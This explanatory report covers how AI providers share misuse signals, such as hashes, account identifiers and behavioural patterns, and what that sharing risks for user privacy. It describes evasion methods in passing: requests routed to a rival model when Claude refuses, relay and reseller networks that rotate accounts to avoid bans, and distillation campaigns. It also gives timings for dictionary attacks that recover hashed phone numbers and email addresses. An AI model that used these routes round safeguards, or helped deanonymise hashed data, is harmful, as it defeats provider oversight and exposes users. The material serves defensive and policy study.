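# Sharing Misuse Signals Across AI Providers Without Sharing User Data

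## How misuse spreads across AI providers, and what a signal is

Signal sharing means that companies tell one another about misuse of their services, so that a fraudster banned by one company does not simply continue at another. A *provider* is a company that offers an AI model or other online service to users. A *signal* is information that one provider shares to help others find misuse, such as a web address, a short code that stands for an image, or the email address behind an account. Companies that share signals under common rules form a *consortium*. Social media and file-hosting companies have shared signals for years to combat terrorist and child sexual abuse material. AI companies started later, and their problem is somewhat different because someone often splits a harmful task between several models, leaving no single harmful file that moves between providers.

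Privacy makes sharing signals hard because the signals that are best for finding abusers tend to be information about people, and nearly everyone in a provider's records has done nothing wrong. Most of the methods therefore aim to let two companies discover that they hold the same item while learning as little as possible about everything else.

### One campaign, several providers

The clearest published case is a network of more than 20 dating apps. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a China-based studio built the apps with Anthropic's Claude models and had Claude play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas talking with at least 25,000 people. The studio also hired workers for tasks Claude could not do, such as live video calls. A small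 model from another company suggested replies for these workers to tap, scored faces for attractiveness, and moderated photos and voice. An image-editing model made the avatars.

No single provider's logs showed the whole scam. Claude's standing instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges. The company behind the image model presumably saw people editing portraits, which looks harmless. Anthropic pieced the operation together and passed the relevant details to the other providers.

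Sometimes two providers separately catch the same people. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier that year to an actor that OpenAI had removed in 2024 under the name "A2Z". OpenAI made the connection by reading Anthropic's public report, after both companies had acted. A private tip can work faster. After OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its platform, Anthropic searched and found an account in Kenya that was producing fake grassroots political posts in batches of exactly 50. Both routes depend on an investigator noticing something and writing it down for someone else.

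In other cases, one model's output becomes the next model's input. A Russia-origin operation, "Stop News", had ChatGPT write a video script, cut it into two-sentence snippets, and asked ChatGPT for a video prompt for each. The prompts were apparently meant for another company's model, though OpenAI could not establish which. A fake-news producer in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts and generated at least 1,500 image prompts. Claude does not make images, so Anthropic thinks the prompts were probably used elsewhere.

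Relay software cuts the view up further. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a China-linked hacking group that used such software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so that its work could move between accounts and companies. (Proxy networks also carried the distillation campaigns against Claude, in which rival laboratories harvested its answers to train their own models.)

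When one provider's model refuses a request, the request may simply go to another provider. Anthropic found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where it does not offer Claude. The platform's developer had set it up to send requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

Sharing between providers cannot catch misuse of models that people run on their own machines, because those models leave no logs with any provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's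 help. The user also described teams that ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this, but it is easy enough to do.

All of these accounts come from companies investigating their own users, and Anthropic says it chose notable cases over typical ones. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it increasingly saw actors using several models, but it gave no count. So the fragment problem is real, but no one knows how large it is.

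### What a provider can share

Signals differ widely in how much they reveal about a person. The least revealing is a description of a technique. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, lists jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) and attack vectors among the things its members may share. A description of a technique doesn't identify anyone, but it can also match innocent users. For example, OpenAI noticed that scammers were asking ChatGPT to remove long dashes from their messages because readers had come to see the dashes as a sign of AI writing, but many honest people make the same request.

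A web address is more specific. Anthropic published the operation's domains, a proxy's network address and the names of two app packages from the dating-app case. A scam site's address normally exposes only the scam, unless it contains a username or is a private link. A network address needs more care because a whole household or office may share it.

The next signal is a hash of a known file, a short code that a fixed procedure computes from the file's contents. Someone who already has the file can recognise it from the code, while others should learn little, though how much they learn depends on the type of hash and how easy the file is to guess.

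A prompt reveals much more, and can include information about people other than the user. OpenAI found that scammers in Cambodia pasted their targets' messages into ChatGPT and asked it to continue the conversation. A provider that shared those prompts as evidence would give the targets' words to other companies.

A behavioural pattern describes what an account does over time, including when it is active, the order of its requests and the structure of its output. The Bangladeshi operation's software asked for 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 image prompts in every batch, and that repeated combination identifies it better than any one headline would. OpenAI says it looks for patterns because so many single requests are ambiguous. A request to translate a text or fix some code, for example, may be part of a crime or somebody's job. But to record a pattern, a provider has to watch an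 account for a while, and the resulting record is a profile of that account.

An account identifier, such as an email address, phone number or username, reveals the most because it leads directly to a person, but it can also be very strong evidence. In one phishing case, OpenAI found that the email address for a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send the phishing messages. Technology companies already share signals about accounts through Lantern, a child-safety programme.

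However, strong evidence about an account is not always evidence about its owner. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials a customer's software uses to call a model. According to Anthropic, the hacktivist's tool rotated between keys so that its traffic blended in with the rightful owners' traffic. Anyone who shared the account details for those keys as a signal would have reported the victims of the theft.

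This ordering is rough. A prompt that asks for a pancake recipe reveals less than the hash of an intimate photograph.

### Two matching tasks, and an invented example

Suppose a scam operator opens an account with Provider A as "Jon Doe" and another with Provider B as "John Doe". The operator uses the same portrait for a fake suitor on both accounts, but resizes it for the second, and asks both models for the same opening message, wording the request differently each time.

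| | Provider A | Provider B | Are the two identical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Jon Doe | John Doe | No, one letter differs |
| Image | The original portrait | The same portrait at half the size | No, the file's data differ |
| Prompt | "Write a warm first message from a widowed engineer who works offshore" | "Draft a friendly opening note from an engineer, a widower, on an oil rig" | No, most of the words differ |

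A person who saw both columns would connect them at once, but neither provider sees both, and a search for identical items would find no matches.

Provider B could ask whether another provider has already seen this portrait or text and judged it part of a scam. This is *recognising known content*, and it does not require anyone to know who uploaded the portrait. Provider B could also ask whether the person behind its John Doe account is the person Provider A banned as Jon Doe. This is *recognising the same actor*, which requires the providers to compare facts about people. Many of these facts are *quasi-identifiers*, details such as a name, address or birth date that help single out a person when combined. For example, many people are named John Doe, but fewer of them also share a birthday and a postcode.

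Similar content at two providers does not prove that the same actor used both. The portrait might be a stock photograph that a dozen honest websites also use. One actor may also leave nothing similar at two providers. In the dating-app case, the avatar model handled pictures and Claude handled chat, so comparing content between the two companies would probably have connected very little, though comparing account or network details might have linked the activity. In the Stop News case, if the operators pasted ChatGPT's video prompts into another model unchanged, the same text passed through two companies, and comparing content could in principle have caught it even if the account names were different.

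A mistake about an actor can also do more harm than a mistake about content. It can make someone a suspected criminal at several companies at once, whereas a mistake about content can lead a moderator to look at a harmless picture or a filter to block it.

### Hashes, thresholds and errors

A *cryptographic hash* is a fixed-length code computed from data that changes completely when the data changes at all. Two providers can compare these codes instead of the files themselves. If the codes match, the files are, for practical purposes, identical, but if they differ, the providers can't tell whether the files were nearly the same or had nothing in common. The scam operator can therefore avoid a match by resizing the portrait or adding an "h" to the name.

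Other hashes are designed to tolerate small changes. A *perceptual hash* is a code for an image or video that stays the same, or nearly the same, when someone alters it slightly. The original portrait and the half-size copy should get similar codes. A *similarity hash* gives similar or matching codes to similar text or files. It is less clear how well this works on the two prompts in the table, which share a meaning but very few words.

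The usual measure of "close together" for codes made of ones and zeros is the *Hamming distance*, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. The strings 10110100 and 10010110 differ in the third and seventh positions, so their distance is 2. Someone must also choose a *threshold*, the distance or similarity score at which the system declares a match. These two strings match if the system accepts distances up to 2, but not if it accepts only distances up to 1.

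Either choice produces errors. A *false match* is a match between two different things, as when another man's portrait happens to get a code close to the scammer's. A *missed match* is a failure to match two versions of the same thing, as when the scammer crops the portrait so heavily that its code falls outside the threshold. With the same hash, loosening the threshold reduces missed matches but increases false ones, and tightening it does the opposite.

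Error rates that sound tiny can still swamp the people who review the results. Say Provider B checks ten million images a day and its rule wrongly matches one in a million. That gives ten false matches a day. If the operator uploads the portrait five times that day and the system catches all five, two out of every three alerts are still about somebody else. (These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any search for something rare.)

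### Who might learn too much, and who might cheat

Another member of the consortium could learn too much. Members are often competitors, and a list of account identifiers is also a partial list of customers. Hashing the identifiers gives only limited protection, because a curious member can mount a *dictionary attack*, in which it hashes every likely input, such as every plausible email address for a John Doe, and looks for the results in the list.

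The operator of the shared database may be able to see even more. Depending on the design, this could include every entry, who submitted it, and what each member later searched for. A thief who breaks in gets whatever the operator stored, and AI companies are already targets. Anthropic describes one criminal group that attacked roughly thirty of them in about four days. What a thief can do with the stolen data depends on how it is encoded. *Hash inversion* means reconstructing an approximation of the original content from its hash, and *re-identification* means working out which person an encoded record belongs to.

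A government may demand the database's records through the courts, or press for its own entries to be added. It could then use the database to identify dissidents who use two names, because the matching that links a scammer's two names would work equally well on theirs.

Some users also cheat, most obviously through *evasion*, which means altering content so that it no longer matches its shared code. This already happens outside AI services. Anthropic found that the dating-app studio varied the internal names in its code across more than 20 apps to defeat the similarity checks that platforms use to connect related apps. Scammers also tend to return after a ban with some part of their behaviour changed.

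A member can also submit bad entries, often through carelessness. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "low-value noise", information that arrives without context or clear relevance to the company receiving it. Deliberate abuse is worse. A member might list a rival's harmless customers as criminals, or someone might engineer a *forced match* by altering harmless content so that it matches the code of prohibited content.

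False accusation is a tested tactic on social media. The Chinese user OpenAI wrote about described provoking a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filing thousands of reports against his replies. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone sent the reports, but it did find that Hui Bo's account was restricted in November 2025. Those reports would have gone only to X, whereas an entry in a shared database reaches every member. An innocent person whose details end up in it may have several accounts closed in the same week and not know which company to complain to.

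## What AI companies share with one another today

The most formal arrangement for sharing signals among AI companies is a voluntary agreement that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. It covers jailbreaks, attacks on models and dangerous capabilities, but leaves out many of the scams and influence campaigns that providers describe in their own reports. In 2026, three of the members reportedly began using the Forum against rival laboratories that copy their models. This is the clearest example of both what AI companies want to compare and how little they have published about the people whose accounts they compare.

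### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, partly to build secure ways of exchanging safety information. Amazon and Meta are now members too. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum's staff spent about a year working out with members' experts and lawyers what the companies could tell one another. Anything they share has to fit one of three categories.

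| Category | What it covers | Examples the Forum gives |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety or security | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (inputs crafted to make a model misbehave), data poisoning (planting bad examples in training data) |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Potential threat actors, attack vectors, cyber-threat indicators |
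| Capabilities of concern | Abilities of a model that could cause large-scale harm | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, autonomous action |

These categories are narrower than they look. If the invented scammer, Jon Doe at one provider and John Doe at another, used a jailbreak to get past Provider A's safeguards, Provider A could share the jailbreak. But if he only asked for a warm message from a widowed engineer, he attacked no model and showed no dangerous capability, so he doesn't clearly fit any category. The dating-app network is a similar case, yet Anthropic passed details of it to other providers. Companies evidently tell each other about some cases that the published categories don't obviously cover.

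The Frontier Model Forum deliberately limited the scope of sharing. In its May 2026 brief, it argues that a narrow scope brings together the teams who build defences against a particular risk, and that companies keep taking part when they receive information useful to them.

The agreement also limits what a member may do with the information it receives. The Forum lists nine permitted uses: threat detection, incident response, monitoring systems, safeguards, vulnerability assessments, model evaluations, safety research, internal safety policy and safe model development, which includes generating synthetic training data to close known safety gaps. Most are explicitly restricted to safety and security purposes. A member that receives a rival's collection of jailbreaks therefore appears to be allowed to use it to strengthen its own filters, but not to win over the rival's customers. None of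 the published documents explains how the Forum checks this or what happens to a member that breaks the rule.

### What the members have exchanged

The earliest exchanges used material that was already public. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its threat reports, the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies and briefed them on the main lessons.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and datasets for testing how models handle them. In May the Forum said that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member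 companies.

These results are difficult to judge from outside because the Forum gives no count of the items shared, no example of an account that one company caught with another's help, and no rate of false matches. Its statements are believable, since a jailbreak that works on one model is often worth testing on another, but they don't show how well the arrangement finds people who move between providers.

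Membership also limits the sharing. In February, the Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced models, and in May it was still "working to expand" the arrangement. In June, its director told a US House subcommittee that the Forum had six member firms, though an outside company could in principle join the sharing without joining the Forum (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). A person banned by all six can still go to a provider that none of them shares information with. The six do not include xAI, which develops Grok, or any Chinese company.

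### What the documents leave out about users

The word "privacy" does not appear in the March 2025 announcement, the February 2026 update or the May 2026 brief. None of the three describes a technique for protecting user data, such as hashing identifiers before sharing them, replacing names with codes, or comparing lists without revealing their contents.

The protections the Forum mentions are mostly for companies. Its legal and technical systems allow "secure, confidential exchange" while protecting intellectual property and keeping members within antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors. A secure channel keeps outsiders from reading what passes through it, but it doesn't limit what the recipient learns. If Provider A sends Provider B an email address over an encrypted channel, Provider B can still read it.

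Some categories of shared information are more likely than others to contain personal data. A company can describe a dangerous capability without mentioning any user, and it can usually describe a jailbreak without naming the person who tried it. A collection of jailbreaks taken from live traffic is more sensitive because it consists of users' own prompts. Personal data would most likely appear in the threats category, since a "potential threat actor" may be a person and a cyber-threat indicator is often a network address or an account name. The permitted uses also include "threat actor profiling", which means building a record of a particular person or group.

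None of this shows that the members exchange raw account records. Their lawyers may remove personal details before anything is shared, or the companies may have agreed not to share account information at all. The public documents are compatible with either. But users cannot learn from them whether a ban at one company could affect them at another, how long the record would be kept, or where to contest it.

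AI companies also meet outside the Forum. Anthropic has joined GIFCT, a consortium against terrorist material online, and companies have shared some prompts through Lantern.

### The distillation campaigns

*Distillation* means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The dispute is about companies that distill another company's model against that company's terms of service.

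In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude by distillation, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought | What Anthropic says tied the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewordings of sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
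| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

That averages around 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The prompts also looked ordinary. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights backed by complete reasoning, which many honest customers also want. The campaigns were recognizable because variations on the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests.

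Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This is weak evidence on its own, because ordinary customers also switch quickly to new models. The metadata is more persuasive, but Anthropic has not published it.

Anthropic identified the culprits by comparing network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In some cases, other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic then shared "technical indicators" with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and relevant authorities. These recipients included governments and went well beyond the Forum's members. Anthropic did not specify what the indicators contained or whether it encoded them before sharing.

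Some of the people behind those accounts may have had nothing to do with distillation. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one as soon as Anthropic bans it. One network held more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers to make detection harder. A customer who bought cheap access from such a reseller broke Anthropic's rules, perhaps without knowing it, but that is much less serious than running an extraction campaign. A company that received a list of the network's accounts could not tell these customers from the laboratories.

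The companies' cooperation became public in April. Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. This fits the agreement's second category, since a banned laboratory that opens false accounts gains unauthorised access to a model.

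Later that month, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote a memo promising that the US government would tell American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate a response, as Security Management reported. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios also argued that distilled models might not maintain their abilities as detection improved.

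In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three laboratories that Anthropic had accused, and it lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models they copied. The agencies say that the six companies spread their requests over several providers, platforms and routes so that no single provider would notice. Software moved requests to another route when a provider blocked the first, and some resellers automatically disguised information about who was sending the requests.

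The advisory is an official accusation that offers more detail than evidence, and at least one of its dates is wrong. It places DeepSeek's copying between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of copied models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. The error doesn't disprove the main claim, which agrees with what Anthropic reported independently about its own service, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's smaller details.

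The agencies advise companies to correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. This requires much more than sharing a list of banned accounts. If a campaign looks normal at each provider, the companies can find it only by comparing accounts that none of them yet has good reason to suspect, and most of those accounts will belong to innocent users.

The agencies also advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is worth less. After a false match, a researcher who sends thousands of similar prompts for a legitimate experiment might get slightly worse answers and never find out why. A banned customer would at least know that something had happened.

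Even thorough sharing would miss some distillation. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that a laboratory can buy records of conversations that third parties have had with a model. The accounts in those records may belong to genuine customers who behave normally, so providers may have nothing suspicious to compare.

### Whose interests the sharing serves

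An obvious objection is that distillation mostly hurts the companies doing the sharing. Unlike a romance scammer, who takes money from a victim, a distiller takes something of commercial value from Anthropic or OpenAI and uses it to compete with them. When three of the largest AI companies pool information about customers who are building rival models, they may be protecting their market as much as the public. It is also unclear where wrongdoing stops and standard industry practice begins, a question Fortune (2026) raised. Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method.

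The companies reply that a copied model loses the original's safeguards. Anthropic argues that a model trained on Claude's answers can pick up dangerous abilities without the protections that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or attack computer networks. If the laboratory that trained the copy then releases it openly, anyone can run it and no provider can monitor how they use it. Meserole made the same argument to Congress and added that state-linked hackers could benefit from faster progress at foreign laboratories.

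This reply has some force, because distillation does improve the models that people can run without any provider seeing how they use them. But Anthropic's claim that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards is a prediction, and its post includes no test of how many a distilled model loses. In the same post, Anthropic argues for restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, a policy that would also hold back its competitors.

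Both motives are probably real, and they lead companies to act the same way so often that an outsider can't tell them apart by looking at what the companies do. The Forum's rule that members use information only for safety and security doesn't help much, because a company can sincerely describe defending its model as security. The distinction still matters for users, since many people would accept a provider passing on the email address of someone seeking help with a nerve agent, but fewer would accept it for a start-up that trained a model on too many of the provider's answers.

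The companies are unsure how much the law lets them share. In June, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information they may exchange under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance would help most on distillation. By then, three of the Forum's members had reportedly been sharing information about distillation for at least two months.

### Sharing methods in public

Companies can avoid much of the privacy problem by publishing how an abuser worked without identifying other users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish threat reports of this kind, and other providers use them. For example, OpenAI recognised "A2Z" in one of Anthropic's reports.

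Anyone can read a public report, including small providers outside the Forum and researchers outside any consortium. Meserole's testimony, for example, relied on Google's and Anthropic's 2025 reports to describe how attackers were using AI, including what Meserole described as the first known malware to get new malicious functions from a general-purpose model while running. A security team that reads about this malware doesn't need any user's name to look for programs that contact a model in an unusual way.

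Anthropic takes a similar approach in its account of the distillation campaigns. It tells other providers to look for huge volumes of repetitive prompts concentrated on a few valuable skills, and for payment methods that many accounts share. It says the metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek but does not name them.

Abusers can also read the reports. A laboratory that learns that synchronised timing exposed its accounts can vary the timing. Reports also tend to come out after the provider has acted, when the abuser may already have moved to another service. A provider that reads about repetitive data-analysis prompts still has to work out which of its heavy users are copying its model and which are analysing data. Each provider does this work internally, which protects privacy, but a campaign spread thinly over five companies may not stand out at any of them.

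The US government has tried to make this exchange more orderly for security incidents. In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a voluntary guide to what AI companies should report when someone attacks their systems or they find a weakness in them. It has checklists for describing an incident and the techniques and technical traces of the attacker. Companies can mark who may see a report with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that range from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). The September advisory on distillation is labeled clear.

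The playbook concerns attacks on AI systems more than misuse of them, so it fits a report on a stolen model better than a report on a romance scam. It rests on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they share cyber-threat indicators if they first remove personal information they know to be unrelated to the threat. The Forum also uses the term "cyber-threat indicators", but it does not state whether its members follow the Act's rule on personal information.

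That legal protection may not last. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) described the Act as close to expiry. At the time, a US government task force was discussing how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks carried out with AI.

### New centres, mostly on paper

Many US industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which competitors warn one another about cyberattacks. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for one devoted to AI. Cybersecurity Dive described it as the first ISAC that would serve a technology instead of a sector such as energy or water. It would probably help AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government on their findings.

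In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that a draft memo on how to set up the AI information-sharing centre was circulating among government departments and that there was no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quoted him describing an "ongoing policy dialogue". The centre does not appear to have launched.

Some of the people who would use the centre doubt that they need it. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, argued for using existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Meserole agreed in June that building on trusted relationships would be quicker than starting new institutions. Both speak for organisations that already run sharing channels, so their preference isn't surprising, but their point about trust is fair. Companies hold back when they fear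 that what they share could bring a penalty or help a competitor, and a new body has to overcome that fear without any existing trust to build on.

A different government group did start work in 2026. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported in July that the White House had brought AI developers together with operators of essential services to share software vulnerabilities that advanced models find. This sharing is useful and poses little privacy risk, since a flaw in a hospital's software is not information about a patient, but it will not identify people who misuse models. By November the White House was promoting an AI task force that did not include CISA, the agency that wrote the playbook. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure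 operators without CISA.

Other plans are further from being put into practice. In July, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argued for an "AI threat fusion center", which remains one writer's proposal. In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, an Nvidia-backed group of more than 120 technology organisations, published plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) explained that members would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would turn them into tests, detection rules and guidance that anyone could use. An independent board would keep any single company from controlling the findings.

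SAFE was still a draft when the Alliance announced it in August, with an open call for others to help write its rules. It focuses mainly on AI systems that go wrong, such as an agent that gets into a network it should not have reached, and less on users who misuse them. In February, six months before the announcement, Andersen had said the government was taking its time over the official centre because it wanted to get the design right so that industry would not feel the need to create a parallel group.

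## Exact hashes of files and account identifiers

Comparing cryptographic hashes works well for unaltered files. It also finds matching email addresses and phone numbers, but hashing gives them almost no privacy because a dictionary attack can recover most of them.

### How an exact match works

Provider A first *normalises* the input, or puts it into a standard form, so that trivial differences don't prevent a match. For example, *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers* (Hagen, Weinert and colleagues, 2022) represents phone numbers as digits only, including the country code. Provider A then hashes the normalised input and submits the hash to the consortium's database. Provider B normalises and hashes its own records in the same way and compares them with the hashes in the database. If two hashes match, someone at Provider B reviews the account before deciding what to do.

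The members have to agree on every detail of how they prepare identifiers for hashing. If they left the country code out of phone numbers, two people in different countries could have the same digits and produce a false match. Reardon, Egelman and colleagues (2026), in *Anonymity, Consent, And Other Noble Lies*, hashed every email address in both uppercase and lowercase, since the two forms give unrelated hashes. Files need no such preparation if the members hash the raw data.

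Suppose the scam operator from the earlier example also gave both providers the same phone number, but typed it differently.

| Signal | Provider A | Provider B | Do the hashes match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait, reused unchanged | Original file | Same file | Yes |
| Portrait, resized | Original file | Half-size copy | No |
| Name | Jon Doe | John Doe | No |
| Phone number | +1 202-555-0143 | 1 (202) 555 0143 | Yes, once both are 12025550143 |

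Normalising makes differently formatted phone numbers match, but it can't do the same for differently spelled names, because no sensible rule turns "Jon" into "John". *Options for encoding names for data linking* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2018) warned the Australian Bureau of Statistics about this problem when the bureau planned to link census records by hashed names. Some encodings tolerate spelling differences, but they leak information in other ways.

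A match on a name is weak evidence that two accounts belong to the same person, because everyone with that name has the same hash. A consortium looking for returning abusers would therefore rather compare phone numbers and email addresses, though both are easy to recover from their hashes. After a match on a phone number, the reviewer still has to check whether the number has a new owner.

### Why hashing protects a file better than an identifier

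Nobody can reverse a good cryptographic hash, so the protection depends on how many guesses a dictionary attack would need. *Vulnerabilities in the use of similarity tables in combination with pseudonymisation* (2017) sets the minimum at 2<sup>112</sup> equally likely inputs. A graphics card that tried ten billion a second would need about 16 quadrillion years to try them all. An original photograph easily contains enough unpredictable detail to meet that standard.

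Identifiers have too few possible values for a hash to hide them. IPv4, the older system of internet addresses, has about 4.3 billion addresses, and *FLAIM*, a 2006 paper about a tool for anonymising network logs, already described making a table of all their hashes as practical. Names are even easier to recover. In a demonstration at the Australian statistics bureau, Culnane and colleagues recovered a volunteer's name from its hash in a few seconds by running through a directory of Australian names.

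Even a large file can be easy to guess if its contents are predictable. If someone has the template for a ten-page form letter in which only the recipient's name changes, they only have to guess the name.

A company that already holds an email address can recognise its hash, just as it can with a file. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, sent hashed email addresses of its visitors and users to Facebook, knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. Facebook allegedly learned who was seeking counselling and used this information to target advertisements. The FTC's staff now warn companies not to treat hashed identifiers as anonymous.

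Every member of a consortium is in a similar position to Facebook. Each member hashes its own customers' addresses and checks them against the shared list for matches, which is a dictionary attack with a short list of candidates. Culnane and colleagues explain that a better hash cannot remove this problem, because any procedure that can match a new name to a stored code can also test every name in a directory.

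### How quickly the guessing works

Hagen and colleagues measured the attack on phone numbers. Their attacker has the hashes that a messaging service receives from its users' address books. This could be the service itself, a thief or a government that demands the data. They narrowed the world's possible mobile numbers to the 118 billion that people could register, and searched them with a consumer graphics card, the NVIDIA RTX 2070 SUPER. Reardon and colleagues obtained about six million hashed email addresses as free samples from four data brokers, companies that trade in personal data. They tried to recover the original addresses using a list of leaked ones, then asked others with larger lists or better tools to try.

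| Hashed identifiers | Candidates | Hardware | Time | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 phone numbers, SHA-1 | 118 billion | One consumer graphics card | 37 seconds | Any number among the candidates |
| 10,000 phone numbers, SHA-256 | 118 billion | The same card | 134 seconds | Any number among the candidates |
| 6.04 million email addresses | 1.65 billion leaked addresses | Not stated | Not stated | 42% |
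| 1.1 million of those addresses | 5.7 billion leaked addresses | Not stated | Not stated | 88% |
| About 6 million email addresses | Repeated guesses, number not stated | Not stated | "A matter of days" | 97% |

SHA-1 and SHA-256 are standard cryptographic hashes. Both are fast to compute, which helps the attacker. SHA-256 is the more secure of the two, but it only made the search a few times slower. The choice of software mattered more, as another way of running the search took 20 hours on the same card.

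For most countries, an attacker would have far fewer than 118 billion numbers to try. Austria alone accounts for almost 94 billion of the candidates because its numbering system allows unusually many numbers, while the United States has about 506 million. At the average speeds in the table, the card would hash all the American numbers in under a second. An attacker could also start with numbers known to be in use. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) describes enumerating three billion WhatsApp accounts.

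Email addresses are harder to recover from hashes because nobody can list every possible one, so the attacker needs a good list or good guesses. Lists are easy to find. Reardon and colleagues found the leaks behind their 1.65 billion addresses in an hour or two of searching, and Hunt's *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed, and We Indexed Them All* describes a single collection with 1.96 billion. Guessing also works without leaked data, because people choose addresses that are easy to remember, which usually makes them easy to guess. Tables of made-up addresses in common patterns recovered more than half of the brokers' hashes.

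These rates come from consumers in marketing databases. A fraudster who generates a random email address for each account may be harder to expose than an honest customer whose address contains their first and last name. If a consortium shares hashed email addresses, the hashing could therefore protect fraudsters better than customers flagged by mistake.

*Four cents to deanonymize* (Acar, Englehardt and Narayanan, 2018) describes a marketing company that offered to recover email addresses from their hashes for four cents each and promised a 70% success rate.

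### What salts and keys change

A *salt* is a random value that a company adds to the input before hashing it. Websites give each stored password its own salt, so an attacker has to start again for every password. Acar and colleagues point out that salting this way doesn't work for matching between companies, because two providers that add different salts to the same email address get different hashes.

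The members could instead all use one public salt. Existing tables of hashes would no longer work, but an attacker could still add the salt to each guess and search from scratch, which takes a minute or two for phone numbers. Changing the salt often would make new tables go out of date sooner, but every member would have to rehash its records each time.

A deliberately slow hash helps more, but it also slows down honest providers. In a benchmark that Hagen and colleagues cite, a graphics card computed 794.6 million SHA-1 hashes a second but only 2.6 with Argon2, a function designed for passwords. At that speed, one card would need about six years to try every American mobile number, and a hundred cards would need about three weeks. But an honest provider with ten million users would need six weeks to hash its own list on one card. An attacker could also skip the full search and test the numbers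 of a few thousand chosen people within an hour.

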